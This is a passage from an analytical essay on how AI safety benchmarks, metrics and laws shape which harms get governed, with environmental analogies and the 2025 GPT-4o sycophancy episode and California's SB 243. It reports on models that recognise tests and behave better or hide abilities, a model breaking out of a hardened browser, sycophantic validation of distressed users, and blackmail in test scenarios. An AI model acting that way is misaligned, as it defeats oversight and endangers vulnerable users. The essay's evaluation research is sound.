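A benchmark can also be accurate but unrelated to the danger a regulator cares about. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) collected 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks and used an AI model to sort them by the abilities and tendencies that the EU's code of practice associates with systemic risk. The model agreed well with human experts on the 597 questions the experts had labelled.

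| What the questions test | Number of questions | Average share of a benchmark's relevant questions |
|---|---|---|
| Making up facts (hallucination) | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Manipulation and deception | 642 | 0.9% |
| Cyberattacks | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 17 | 0.004% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
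| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Autonomous AI research | 0 | 0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one question can belong to several categories. The averages give each benchmark equal weight, so reliability has a larger share than bias despite having fewer questions.

The large question counts overstate how directly the benchmarks test for these harms. About 89,000 of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and the judge counted them because a wrong answer to a factual question can be an invented fact. Prandi and colleagues also calculate that 88.2% of all the questions bear on harmful manipulation, but that figure includes questions about hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the total, test manipulation directly.

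Some of the judge's labels are hard to believe. It labeled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, as testing whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully. The counts of zero are more convincing, since a general-knowledge exam is unlikely to test whether a model can escape human control.

The zeros show that popular public benchmarks miss these dangers, not that nobody tests for them. Prandi and colleagues chose benchmarks that big developers often cite, plus Humanity's Last Exam, and left out the specialised tests for these dangers that laboratories and government institutes run. Their own survey of company documents lists SecureBio, a biosecurity test used by OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is not among the six benchmarks they chose. OpenAI's tests of whether its Astra model could carry out cyberattacks would not count either. Prandi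 and colleagues reply that confidential tests are not part of any standard system of public accountability, which is a fair complaint but does not mean that the tests don't exist.

### Nearly 800 measures of ethics

Research on AI ethics has the opposite emphasis, but it also has gaps. In *Measuring What Matters* (not Bean's similarly titled paper), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures from 257 computing papers and sorted them under 11 ethical principles. Fairness (46.4%), transparency (21.1%), privacy (14.2%) and trust (10.6%) accounted for about 90% of the measures. The other seven principles, which include dignity, sustainability and responsibility, shared the rest.

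The researchers then compared the measures with a list of harms that people suffer. They found no measures for violence that technology makes easier, or for cultural, socio-economic, or political and civic harm. They also found no case where anyone had traced a measurement of one component, such as the model or its training data, to a harm that users experienced.

Only 26.9% of the measures had explicit criteria for interpreting the result, and few papers discussed where to set a threshold. Apart from some work on energy and emissions, the measures also tended to describe a single moment, although many social harms build up slowly. For example, a test might find that 2% of a chatbot's answers flatter the user without showing how a year of flattery affects the user's judgment.

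Rismani and colleagues stopped collecting papers in February 2024, so they missed newer measures, and they looked mainly at research on single-purpose systems. But to measure political or cultural harm, researchers would have to follow people and institutions for a long time, not just write new test questions.

### Do safety scores measure safety?

A model can also improve its safety score simply by becoming more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score that combined its results on 12 general benchmarks. They then calculated how well the models' ranking by capability agreed with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

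| Benchmark | What a higher safety score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to bypass its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
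| WMDP, biology questions | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. Ren and colleagues warn that developers can use such benchmarks for "safetywashing", or presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. Scores on some other benchmarks correlated negatively with capability, which shows that some dangers got worse as models improved.

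The choice of formula can determine whether a benchmark tracks capability. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Model A gives every answer 60% confidence and gets 60% right, so its confidence is perfectly accurate. Model B gives every answer 99% confidence and gets 90% right, so it is overconfident. A common metric, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better:

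- Model A: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24
- Model B: 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.99² ≈ 0.10

Model B has the better Brier score because the metric also rewards getting more answers right. In the experiments, Brier scores had a 0.96 correlation with accuracy, while a metric that isolates errors in confidence had a 0.20 correlation.

A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with general capability. If more capable models tell fewer patients something false, patients are safer, whatever the reason. But the score can't show that the developer did anything extra to make the model safe.

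In later studies, the relationship between capability and safety varies by test. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which covers long tasks on a computer, found that more capable models were generally safer. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety and their positions in a popular chatbot ranking. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which surveyed 40 benchmarks, notes that several offer preliminary evidence that more capable models misbehave more or are easier to attack.

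More recent models show a similar split. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about applying human rights to people's lives, scores capability and the avoidance of harm separately. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. For 11 of the 15 models, the social harm score was the lowest of six.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the studies disagree. Among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, those with more knowledge tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44. When the researchers expanded the group to 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16, though the change could be due to chance. The result can therefore depend on which models researchers include, as well as on what they test.

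They also found that a useless strategy could get a respectable safety score. In the benchmark R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that labelled everything unsafe would catch every unsafe record and be right 52.7% of the time. The benchmark's main metric, F1, combines these two figures:

F1 = (2 × 0.527 × 1) / (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.69

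Five of the 21 real models scored lower than that, even though all five could somewhat distinguish safe from unsafe records. Another benchmark, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a model can look safe because it tried to do harm and failed. Making that model more competent may lower its safety score even if it is no more willing to do harm.

### Danger tests in late 2026

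The leading models now get close to full marks on many tests that were hard a year or two ago, including some tests of dangerous abilities. These tests can still identify a weaker model, but they can't show which of two strong models is more dangerous or how far either model's abilities exceed what the test measures. For example, Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench could not show how much further its abilities went.

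Models have also become better at recognising tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, or hide an ability. Testers can make scenarios more realistic and monitor models after release, but they can't be sure that good behaviour in a test will continue outside it.

These problems make reassuring results less reliable than alarming ones. When Astra broke out of a hardened browser, that was direct evidence that it could. A failure could have meant that it lacked the ability, that the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, or that it held back.

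### How scores enter law and release decisions

In a company's safety framework, a score usually starts a decision, as it did with Astra, but does not settle it. In the EU, benchmarks can help the Commission decide which models pose systemic risk, and providers use test results as part of the evidence in their own risk assessments. Prandi and colleagues argue that public benchmarks are not enough for this. They want regulators to ask for several kinds of evidence, including results from attacks by expert testers and from monitoring after release.

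This process favors dangers that are easy to test for. A small team can test whether a model breaks into a computer, get a clear result before release and compare it with a level the company has already set. The team cannot do the same for a slow loss of trust in the news, which may appear only after years of use and have many other causes. OpenAI's framework makes this explicit by listing only dangers the company can test for.

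Yu and colleagues see the same problem in benchmarks generally. They argue that easily understood metrics can satisfy researchers, businesses, campaigners and journalists while missing what matters most to the people affected. They do not test this interpretation.

The number of available tests, however, is a poor predictor of which harms get governed. The six public benchmarks contain 56,249 questions on bias and 31 on cyberattacks, yet of the two, only cyberattacks are on the EU code's mandatory list. Rismani and colleagues' collection also has more measures for fairness than for any other principle. Companies may have built good private tests for cyberattacks because they had already decided that the danger was serious.

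Unlike most bias tests, the cyber tests have a result that forces somebody to make a decision. Bias tests could have one too. Rismani and colleagues mention a common rule of thumb that a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's. If a model recommended 50% of one group of job applicants and 38% of another, the ratio would be 76% and the model would fail. But failing would not trigger the safeguards attached to the companies' danger lists, because discrimination is not on those lists.

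## How pressure on measured harms affects unmeasured ones

A failed cyberattack test can delay a model's release, but a failed bias test usually can't. A company therefore has a reason to put its best testers on cyberattacks. That might leave fewer people to work on bias, or the testers might build tools that help with both.

Economists have studied the same problem in ordinary jobs. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses plans to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to spend less time on what the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

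### A company with two harms to reduce

The original model includes pay, risk and measurement error, but a simpler version is enough here. A company puts effort a into a harm with a published figure and effort b into a harm without one. Customers, campaigners or regulators can see the figure, and their pressure makes each unit of a worth p to the company. Nobody outside can reward b, but the company has some concern of its own, v, for the unmeasured harm. Its staff may care about it, or its lawyers may worry about future claims. The total cost of the effort is:

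(a² + b²)/2 + gab

The squared terms make each extra unit of effort cost more than the last. Work on one harm raises the cost of work on the other if g, a number between −1 and 1, is positive, and lowers it if g is negative.

The company increases each kind of effort until the next unit would cost as much as it is worth:

- p = a + gb
- v = b + ga

Replacing a in the second equation with p − gb gives v = b + gp − g²b, and therefore:

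b = (v − gp)/(1 − g²)

Here is what happens when v = 1 and outside pressure rises from 1 to 1.8:

| | Pressure (p) | Effort on measured harm (a) | Effort on unmeasured harm (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efforts compete (g = 0.5) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| | 1.8 | 1.73 | 0.13 |
| Efforts help each other (g = −0.5) | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| | 1.8 | 3.07 | 2.53 |

When efforts to reduce the measured and unmeasured harms compete, the extra pressure on the measured harm cuts work on the unmeasured one by 80%. People who follow only the published figure would see a large improvement.

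With g = 0.5 in the equation v = b + ga, the company gives up half a unit of work on the unmeasured harm for every unit it adds on the measured one. This leaves the public worse off only if a unit of work on the unmeasured harm does more than twice as much good as a unit on the measured one.

Pressure also can't reduce effort that a company isn't making. If the company has no concern for the unmeasured harm (v = 0) and the efforts compete, b is zero however strong the pressure is. But if g = −0.5, the same company would put 0.67 units of effort into the unmeasured harm when p = 1, because that effort makes its work on the measured harm easier.

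Efforts to reduce two different harms usually compete when they need the same staff, money or computing power. They can also conflict for physical reasons, when reducing one harm causes another. One effort helps the other when the same repair reduces both harms, as when a factory seals a pipe that was leaking two chemicals.

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that if an important task can't be measured and competes with a measurable one, it may be best to offer no reward for the measurable one. They use this to explain why contracts for home remodelling rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, because the bonus could tempt the builder to rush the parts the owner can't easily check. They also recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. An AI company could do something similar by giving its bias team a separate budget that managers can't spend on cyberattack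 tests.

### Goodhart's law is a different problem

In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, tried to improve her performance rating by giving her students answers to a statewide test, which made their scores a less accurate measure of what they knew. If a teacher instead drops creative writing to drill arithmetic, the arithmetic scores may still be accurate while the students' writing gets worse.

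The Greenville case is an example of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. A measure can remain good after it becomes a target, contrary to the popular version of the law. Los Angeles restaurants had strong reasons to treat their hygiene grade as a target, yet hospital admissions for food-related illness fell.

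An independent check on the measured harm can usually separate the two problems. If the published figure improves but the harm it stands for doesn't decrease, the problem is Goodhart's law. If the figure improves and that harm does decrease, but another harm gets worse, the company may have neglected the other harm or moved the damage there. The two problems can occur together, but they need different remedies. For example, a better arithmetic test would have caught the cheating in Greenville but wouldn't have helped creative writing.

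### Clean air one day in six

Air monitoring in the United States is an unusually good test of Goodhart's law. The Clean Air Act limits particulate matter, the tiny particles in smoke and dust. If a county exceeds the limits, its factories face stricter rules and it may lose federal money for roads. To save money, the EPA lets many monitoring sites sample the air only once every six days, on dates it publishes before the year begins.

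*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite data to compare particle pollution on monitored days with pollution on the five unmonitored days between them. The study covered 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, which is about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was more than 7% in counties whose readings in the previous month had been above the annual limit.

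Hardly anything else follows a six-day cycle, so the gap is hard to explain without the monitoring schedule. There was no gap around sites that sampled every day, and the gap disappeared around sites that closed. Zou also looked at more than 800 sites that measure hazardous air pollutants, mostly on the same six-day schedule but with no regulatory standard to meet. There was no gap around these sites either, which suggests that the threat of penalties caused the behaviour and that measurement alone would not have.

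A gap of 1.6% can matter near the limit. If the ground monitors followed the same pattern as the satellite data, they would understate a county's average by about 1.3%, because they sampled one day in six and the other five were dirtier. A county with a true average of 15.1 micrograms per cubic metre would record 14.9 and pass the annual limit of 15.

Zou found little sign, however, that polluters made up for the clean days by polluting more on the others. When monitoring sites closed, pollution rose on the days that used to be monitored and hardly changed on the rest. The official average was too low, but the air on unmonitored days was probably no worse than it would have been without any monitoring. In the simple model, that corresponds to a g of about zero.

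Local governments seem to have contributed, since they were 10% more likely to issue warnings asking people to drive less and save energy on monitored days than on unmonitored ones. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) looked for a cruder tactic, officials turning off monitors when they expected bad air. The researchers tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters with suspicious patterns in 14 metropolitan areas.

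More frequent sampling may remove much of the problem. Where monitors took a sample every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant.

### From the air into the water

The same law may also have moved pollution from air to water. When a monitor records a violation, states tend to regulate the factories closest to it. *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution* (Gibson, 2019) used the Toxics Release Inventory to compare factories within about a kilometre of such a monitor with unregulated factories. The regulated factories cut their particulate releases into the air by 38%, but their releases into water rose by 105%.

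Some equipment that cleans air produces dirty water. A wet scrubber sprays water and chemicals through exhaust gas to trap pollutants, and the factory then has to dispose of the contaminated liquid. Gibson's 2016 working paper mentions a power station that installed scrubbers after lawsuits over air quality, then dumped their waste in the Allegheny River.

The percentages may overstate the shift. If a factory released 100,000 pounds into the air and 1,000 pounds into water, a 38% cut in air releases would remove 38,000 pounds, and a 105% rise in water releases would add 1,050. Whether people were better off would depend on how toxic the chemicals were and who drank the water, which Gibson did not try to establish.

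Companies also moved pollution to their unregulated factories. When regulation affected one of a company's factories, air emissions at its unregulated ones rose by 13% according to the working paper and 11% according to the published version. The working paper estimates that the increase cancelled out 57% of the reduction at regulated factories.

Three earlier studies looked for a shift in pollution from air to water or land under the Clean Air Act and found none. Gibson thinks two of them missed it because they treated every factory in a county as regulated, although only those near a failing monitor cut their emissions. That is plausible, but he chose his one-kilometre cutoff for "near" using the same data, and the disagreement between the studies is a good reason not to treat his estimate as settled.

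Water pollution rose in this case even though it was measured. Factories reported it to the same public inventory as their air pollution, but the rules for the two differed. Gibson's data covered 689 chemicals, while the Clean Water Act's priority list had only 126. In 2015 the EPA issued a rule on water discharges from power stations that specifically targeted waste from air-cleaning equipment.

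By contrast, Bui's study of oil refineries found that refineries under stricter controls on ordinary air pollutants also released less toxic air pollution. The two findings are compatible because sealing a leak or burning less fuel can reduce several air pollutants at once, while a scrubber moves pollution from the air into water. To predict a rule's side effects, a regulator therefore needs to know how companies are likely to comply with it.

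### Europe's diesel cars

Diesel engines emit less carbon dioxide per kilometre than comparable petrol engines but more nitrogen oxides, which damage lungs and help form fine particles and ozone. Many European governments taxed diesel fuel less than petrol, and several later based car taxes on carbon dioxide emissions, which gave buyers another reason to choose diesel. By the early 2010s, about half of new cars sold in western Europe were diesels.

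In *Impact of excess NOx emissions from diesel cars on air quality, public health and eutrophication in Europe* (2017), Jonson and colleagues attributed roughly 10,000 early deaths a year to nitrogen oxides from diesel cars and vans. They estimated that about half of those deaths would have been avoided if the vehicles had met legal emission limits on the road.

Europe measured cars' nitrogen oxide emissions in laboratory tests, but many cars emitted several times as much in ordinary driving. Volkswagen programmed cars to recognise the test and run more cleanly during it. The deaths from emissions above the limits are therefore largely an example of Goodhart's law. The other deaths are closer to the trade-off in the multitask model, because governments rewarded low carbon emissions more strongly than low nitrogen oxide emissions. Carbon policy is not to blame for all 10,000 deaths, since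 drivers also bought diesels to save fuel, and some of the tax advantages were older than governments' concern about the climate.

### Choosing the best of 27 scores

AI companies also respond to what others measure, and the clearest evidence comes from leaderboards. On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, a user sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

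*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on Arena shortly before releasing Llama 4. Companies did not have to publish the scores of versions they never released, so they could test many versions and publish only the best score. This can inflate a company's ranking even if all the versions are equally good, because each score is partly luck.

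To show this, the researchers submitted the same model to Arena twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores did not really differ. But a company that could publish only the higher score would still have gained 17 points by chance. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

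The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues say in one place that testing 10 versions adds about 100 points in a simulation, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. Arena replied that the simulation relied on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. Arena calculated that a company testing 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would shrink as new votes came in.

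Even 11 points could move a model up three or four places on Arena. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top model beat the model in 20th place only 58% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 56 points, or about 3 points per place. Hays and colleagues also prove that a company can benefit from submitting near-identical copies of a model even when all of them are public. They propose asking each company to rank its own models, then lowering the score of any model that does better in the votes than one its maker ranked above it.

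Small differences in rank often mean little. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on another leaderboard, which uses fixed tests. In 391 pairs, the evidence did not show that the higher-ranked model was better, even before allowing for private testing.

According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies may still test several private versions, but Arena marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until the model has enough new votes. This should remove most of the luck from the published score, but it doesn't reveal how the other versions did. The programmer Simon Willison made a similar objection to Arena's first response in 2025, arguing that the hidden scores would help people judge how well companies were doing.

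A company can also train a model to do well on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model on the same amount of data, varying the share that came from Arena. On a test built from Arena questions, the version with no Arena data won 23.5% of its contests against a Llama model, while the version with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Between these two versions, the score on the general-knowledge exam MMLU fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objected that an AI judge had scored the contests and that the test had only 500 fixed questions, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

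If it does carry over, the experiment shows a large gain on the target and almost no loss on the exam. The leaderboard score would exaggerate how much the model had improved, as Goodhart's law predicts, but the training did not noticeably reduce the model's general knowledge. The experiment did not test for any harm. For example, votes might reward flattery, as training on user approval can, and neither score would measure it.

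### The missing evidence on AI harms

There seems to be no direct evidence that reporting on one AI harm has reduced or increased the attention companies give to another. The environmental studies make both effects plausible, but they can't show which is more common in AI.

Reports on new models do not establish that pressure on measured harms leads companies to neglect unmeasured ones. Reuel and colleagues found that companies reported less about environmental impacts between 2022 and 2025, while they were also adopting frontier safety frameworks, but competition and a wish to avoid bad publicity could explain the decline just as well. Reporting on bias recovered after mid-2025, when the EU's code had just left discrimination off its mandatory list. If the code had been drawing attention away from bias, we would expect that reporting to fall, although the number of models is too small to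 rule out such an effect. The scores also measure what companies published, which may differ from the work they did.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matches 1,901 AI incidents with companies' regular filings. It records whether a company had disclosed that type of risk when the incident began and whether its next filing did. These data can show whether companies start to mention a risk after an incident, but not whether they then do less about other risks. The paper also cites research in which share prices reacted less to an incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. That could encourage companies to list as many risks as possible without doing more about any of them.

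*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a common format for reporting test results and warns that this format could crowd out other ways of documenting them. The paper gives no evidence that this has happened.

The monitoring that OpenAI introduced for its Astra model shows why the effect is hard to predict. The monitoring uses computing power that OpenAI can't use for anything else, so in that respect work on cyberattacks competes with work on other harms. But a company with a system that reads everything a model does with its tools might need few extra resources to add a check for fraud or leaks of personal data. Whether OpenAI has added such checks matters more than how much computing power the monitoring uses.

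California's SB 53 could provide a better test. Researchers could compare companies above and below the law's revenue threshold, before and after January 2026. If the law drew effort away from other harms, work on bias or privacy should have fallen at the larger companies relative to the smaller ones. But few companies build models large enough for the law to cover, and researchers would need to know how many staff and how much computing power each company devotes to each harm, which companies rarely publish.

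## How a harm without a metric came to be governed: chatbots and users in distress

Another California law, SB 243, covers a harm on which OpenAI had published no figures when the governor signed the bill. A chatbot can make a distressed person worse by agreeing with whatever they say, and in early 2025 OpenAI did not test for that tendency before releasing its models. Before the end of the year, the company was sued over a boy's death and faced a federal inquiry, and California passed SB 243. The order of these events helps show whether a harm needs a metric before anyone governs it.

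| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 January 2025 | SB 243 enters the California legislature |
| 11 April 2025 | Adam Raine dies |
| 25 April 2025 | OpenAI finishes releasing an update that makes ChatGPT flatter its users |
| 26 August 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI |
| 11 September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission questions seven chatbot companies |
| 13 October 2025 | SB 243 becomes law |
| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI publishes estimates of how many users show signs of distress |
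| 14 October 2026 | Eight states sue OpenAI |
| 1 July 2027 | Annual reporting under SB 243 begins |

### An update that passed its tests

The April update changed GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched in ChatGPT in May 2024. To train such a model, OpenAI has it write answers to a prompt, scores them using several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

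According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the new signal, together with other changes, probably weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The updated model flattered people and also ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", behaviour that AI researchers call sycophancy.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, including tests of the model's behaviour, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly dealt with malicious users, although staff also checked how the model answered questions about suicide and health. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one, and the new version did well.

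That last check had the same weakness as the training. Suppose 70 out of 100 people give a thumbs-up when a chatbot praises their business plan, and only 50 do when it points out a serious flaw. Training on thumbs-up data teaches the model to praise plans, and the model then appears to improve in a trial that counts thumbs-ups. Neither the training data nor the trial records how many people went on to lose their savings.

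Some of the expert testers who try out each model by hand said this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but had not told the testers to look for it, and no test in the release process tracked it. The company was also researching emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not yet made that work part of the process. So OpenAI had to weigh good metrics against a few people's impressions. It relied on the metrics, and later called this "the wrong call".

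OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on a Friday, and by Sunday it could see from early use and user feedback that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. In its first public statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI was able to withdraw the update without a sycophancy test, though such a test might have prevented the release.

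OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch if testers' judgement or a rough proxy pointed to a problem, even when user trials looked good. This was a change of direction, since the company had dropped persuasion from its safety framework only the month before.

### A death, a lawsuit and an inquiry

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. His parents allege that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him detailed information about methods, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide* (2025). They accuse OpenAI of knowingly putting profit above safety when it launched GPT-4o in 2024.

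He died two weeks before the flattering update, so it cannot have contributed to his death. OpenAI was already testing how its models answered questions about suicide, so a complete lack of testing cannot explain his death either. The tests may have judged single answers when they should have judged whole conversations, because a model can answer separate questions acceptably and still do harm over a conversation that lasts for months. By October 2025, OpenAI had built a new set of tests from long, difficult conversations.

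The Raines' *Complaint* (2025) includes claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. A court can decide these claims by examining one boy's chat logs, without knowing how many other users had similar conversations. Measurement still matters to the case. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports the complaint's argument that OpenAI had documented the themes of Adam's conversations in detail and could have stopped them, as it does when users ask for copyrighted material. If that is right, the company had information about the danger that the public lacked.

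A week after the lawsuit, OpenAI announced safeguards to be introduced over the next 120 days. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), it had begun to send some conversations that showed signs of acute distress to models that reason for longer, which it said followed its safety guidelines more consistently. This required software that could recognise distress, which OpenAI could also use to count those conversations.

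The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, opened its inquiry on 11 September, as Ortutay (2025) reported in *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem*. The FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain, among other things, how they "measure, test, and monitor" harm to children and teenagers, so it was asking for metrics rather than acting on them. It used its power to conduct broad studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that these studies often take years to produce a public report.

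More has happened in the courts. A Californian *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) now lists *Raine* among the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the accusations resemble those that Meta had settled in August. On 16 October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, the families were still finding out in late 2026 whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

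### What California's law requires

SB 243 was already before the legislature when Adam Raine died. AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, dates the proposal to 30 January 2025. Neither his death nor the GPT-4o update could have prompted the bill, though both may have helped it pass.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to "companion chatbots", meaning systems that give human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. The law sets no threshold for training compute, revenue or number of users, so a small company with a small model has the same duties as a large one.

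A company that offers such a chatbot must tell users that it isn't human if a reasonable person might think it was. The company may not let the chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line, and the company must publish its details. If the company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind them at least every three hours to take a break. The company must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images.

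Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law relies on these lawsuits for enforcement and doesn't set up an agency to inspect chatbots.

Companies must report only one number, and this requirement is much weaker than these duties. From July 2027, they must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, and the office will publish the data. Suppose that 10,000 of a chatbot's users express suicidal thoughts in a year and the company's software detects half of them, so the chatbot issues 5,000 referrals. If the software improves the next year and detects 8,000 out of another 10,000, referrals rise by 60% even though no more users are in distress. A company whose software detected none of these users would report zero. The count also doesn't show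 whether anyone contacted the crisis line.

Companies must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the law doesn't name a method. It also limits the annual report to the number of referrals and descriptions of the company's protocols. Even if a company had a good estimate of how many of its users were suicidal, the report would not include it.

SB 243 largely fits Weil and colleagues' advice to turn to approaches such as standards where no agreed metric exists. It requires companies to warn, refer and remind users, and it sets no maximum for the share of harmful answers. The EU's duty to document the energy use of AI models also came before there was an agreed method for measuring it. That duty is hard to carry out without such a method, but a company can show a crisis line's number without knowing how many people need it.

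### From 0.15% to 1.2 million people

Two weeks after SB 243 became law, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for three kinds of distress. The Decoder converted the percentages into numbers of people, using a figure of roughly 800 million weekly users:

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
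|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of a psychosis or mania emergency | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The second row equals 0.0015 × 800,000,000, or 1,200,000 users. If the number of users grew by half and the rate stayed the same, it would be 1.8 million. The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. The message figure for suicide also uses a broader definition than the user figure, because it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

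OpenAI calls these conversations extremely rare and warns that small differences in how it measures them can change the numbers a lot. Detection software flags some people who are fine and misses some who are not. If 1,000 of a million users have suicidal plans, and the software finds 800 of them and wrongly flags 700 other people, it flags 1,500 in total, or 0.15%. It would also flag 0.15% if 3,000 users had such plans and it found half of them with no false alarms. Among 800 million users, the first case means 800,000 people with suicidal plans and the second means 2.4 million. OpenAI did not publish the error rates that outsiders would need to choose between the two.

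The estimates also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of these users would have been in distress anyway, and some may have received good advice. OpenAI reported separately on the quality of the answers. In tests made of difficult conversations, its automated graders scored how often two versions of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted:

| Subject of the test | Previous GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
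|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so multiplying 1.2 million people by the remaining 9% of bad answers about suicide wouldn't show how many people get bad answers in ordinary use. For ordinary use, the company estimated that answers falling short of its guidelines had become 65% less common for suicide and for severe symptoms, and about 80% less common for emotional reliance. But it didn't publish the rates behind these reductions. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% of answers to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people received one answer, 42,000 would still get a bad one in the first case and 4,200 in the second.

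OpenAI also decides what counts as a good answer, with help from more than 170 clinicians. Some of them compared the new model with GPT-4o and found that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers. The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts often differ about what a chatbot should say to someone in distress.

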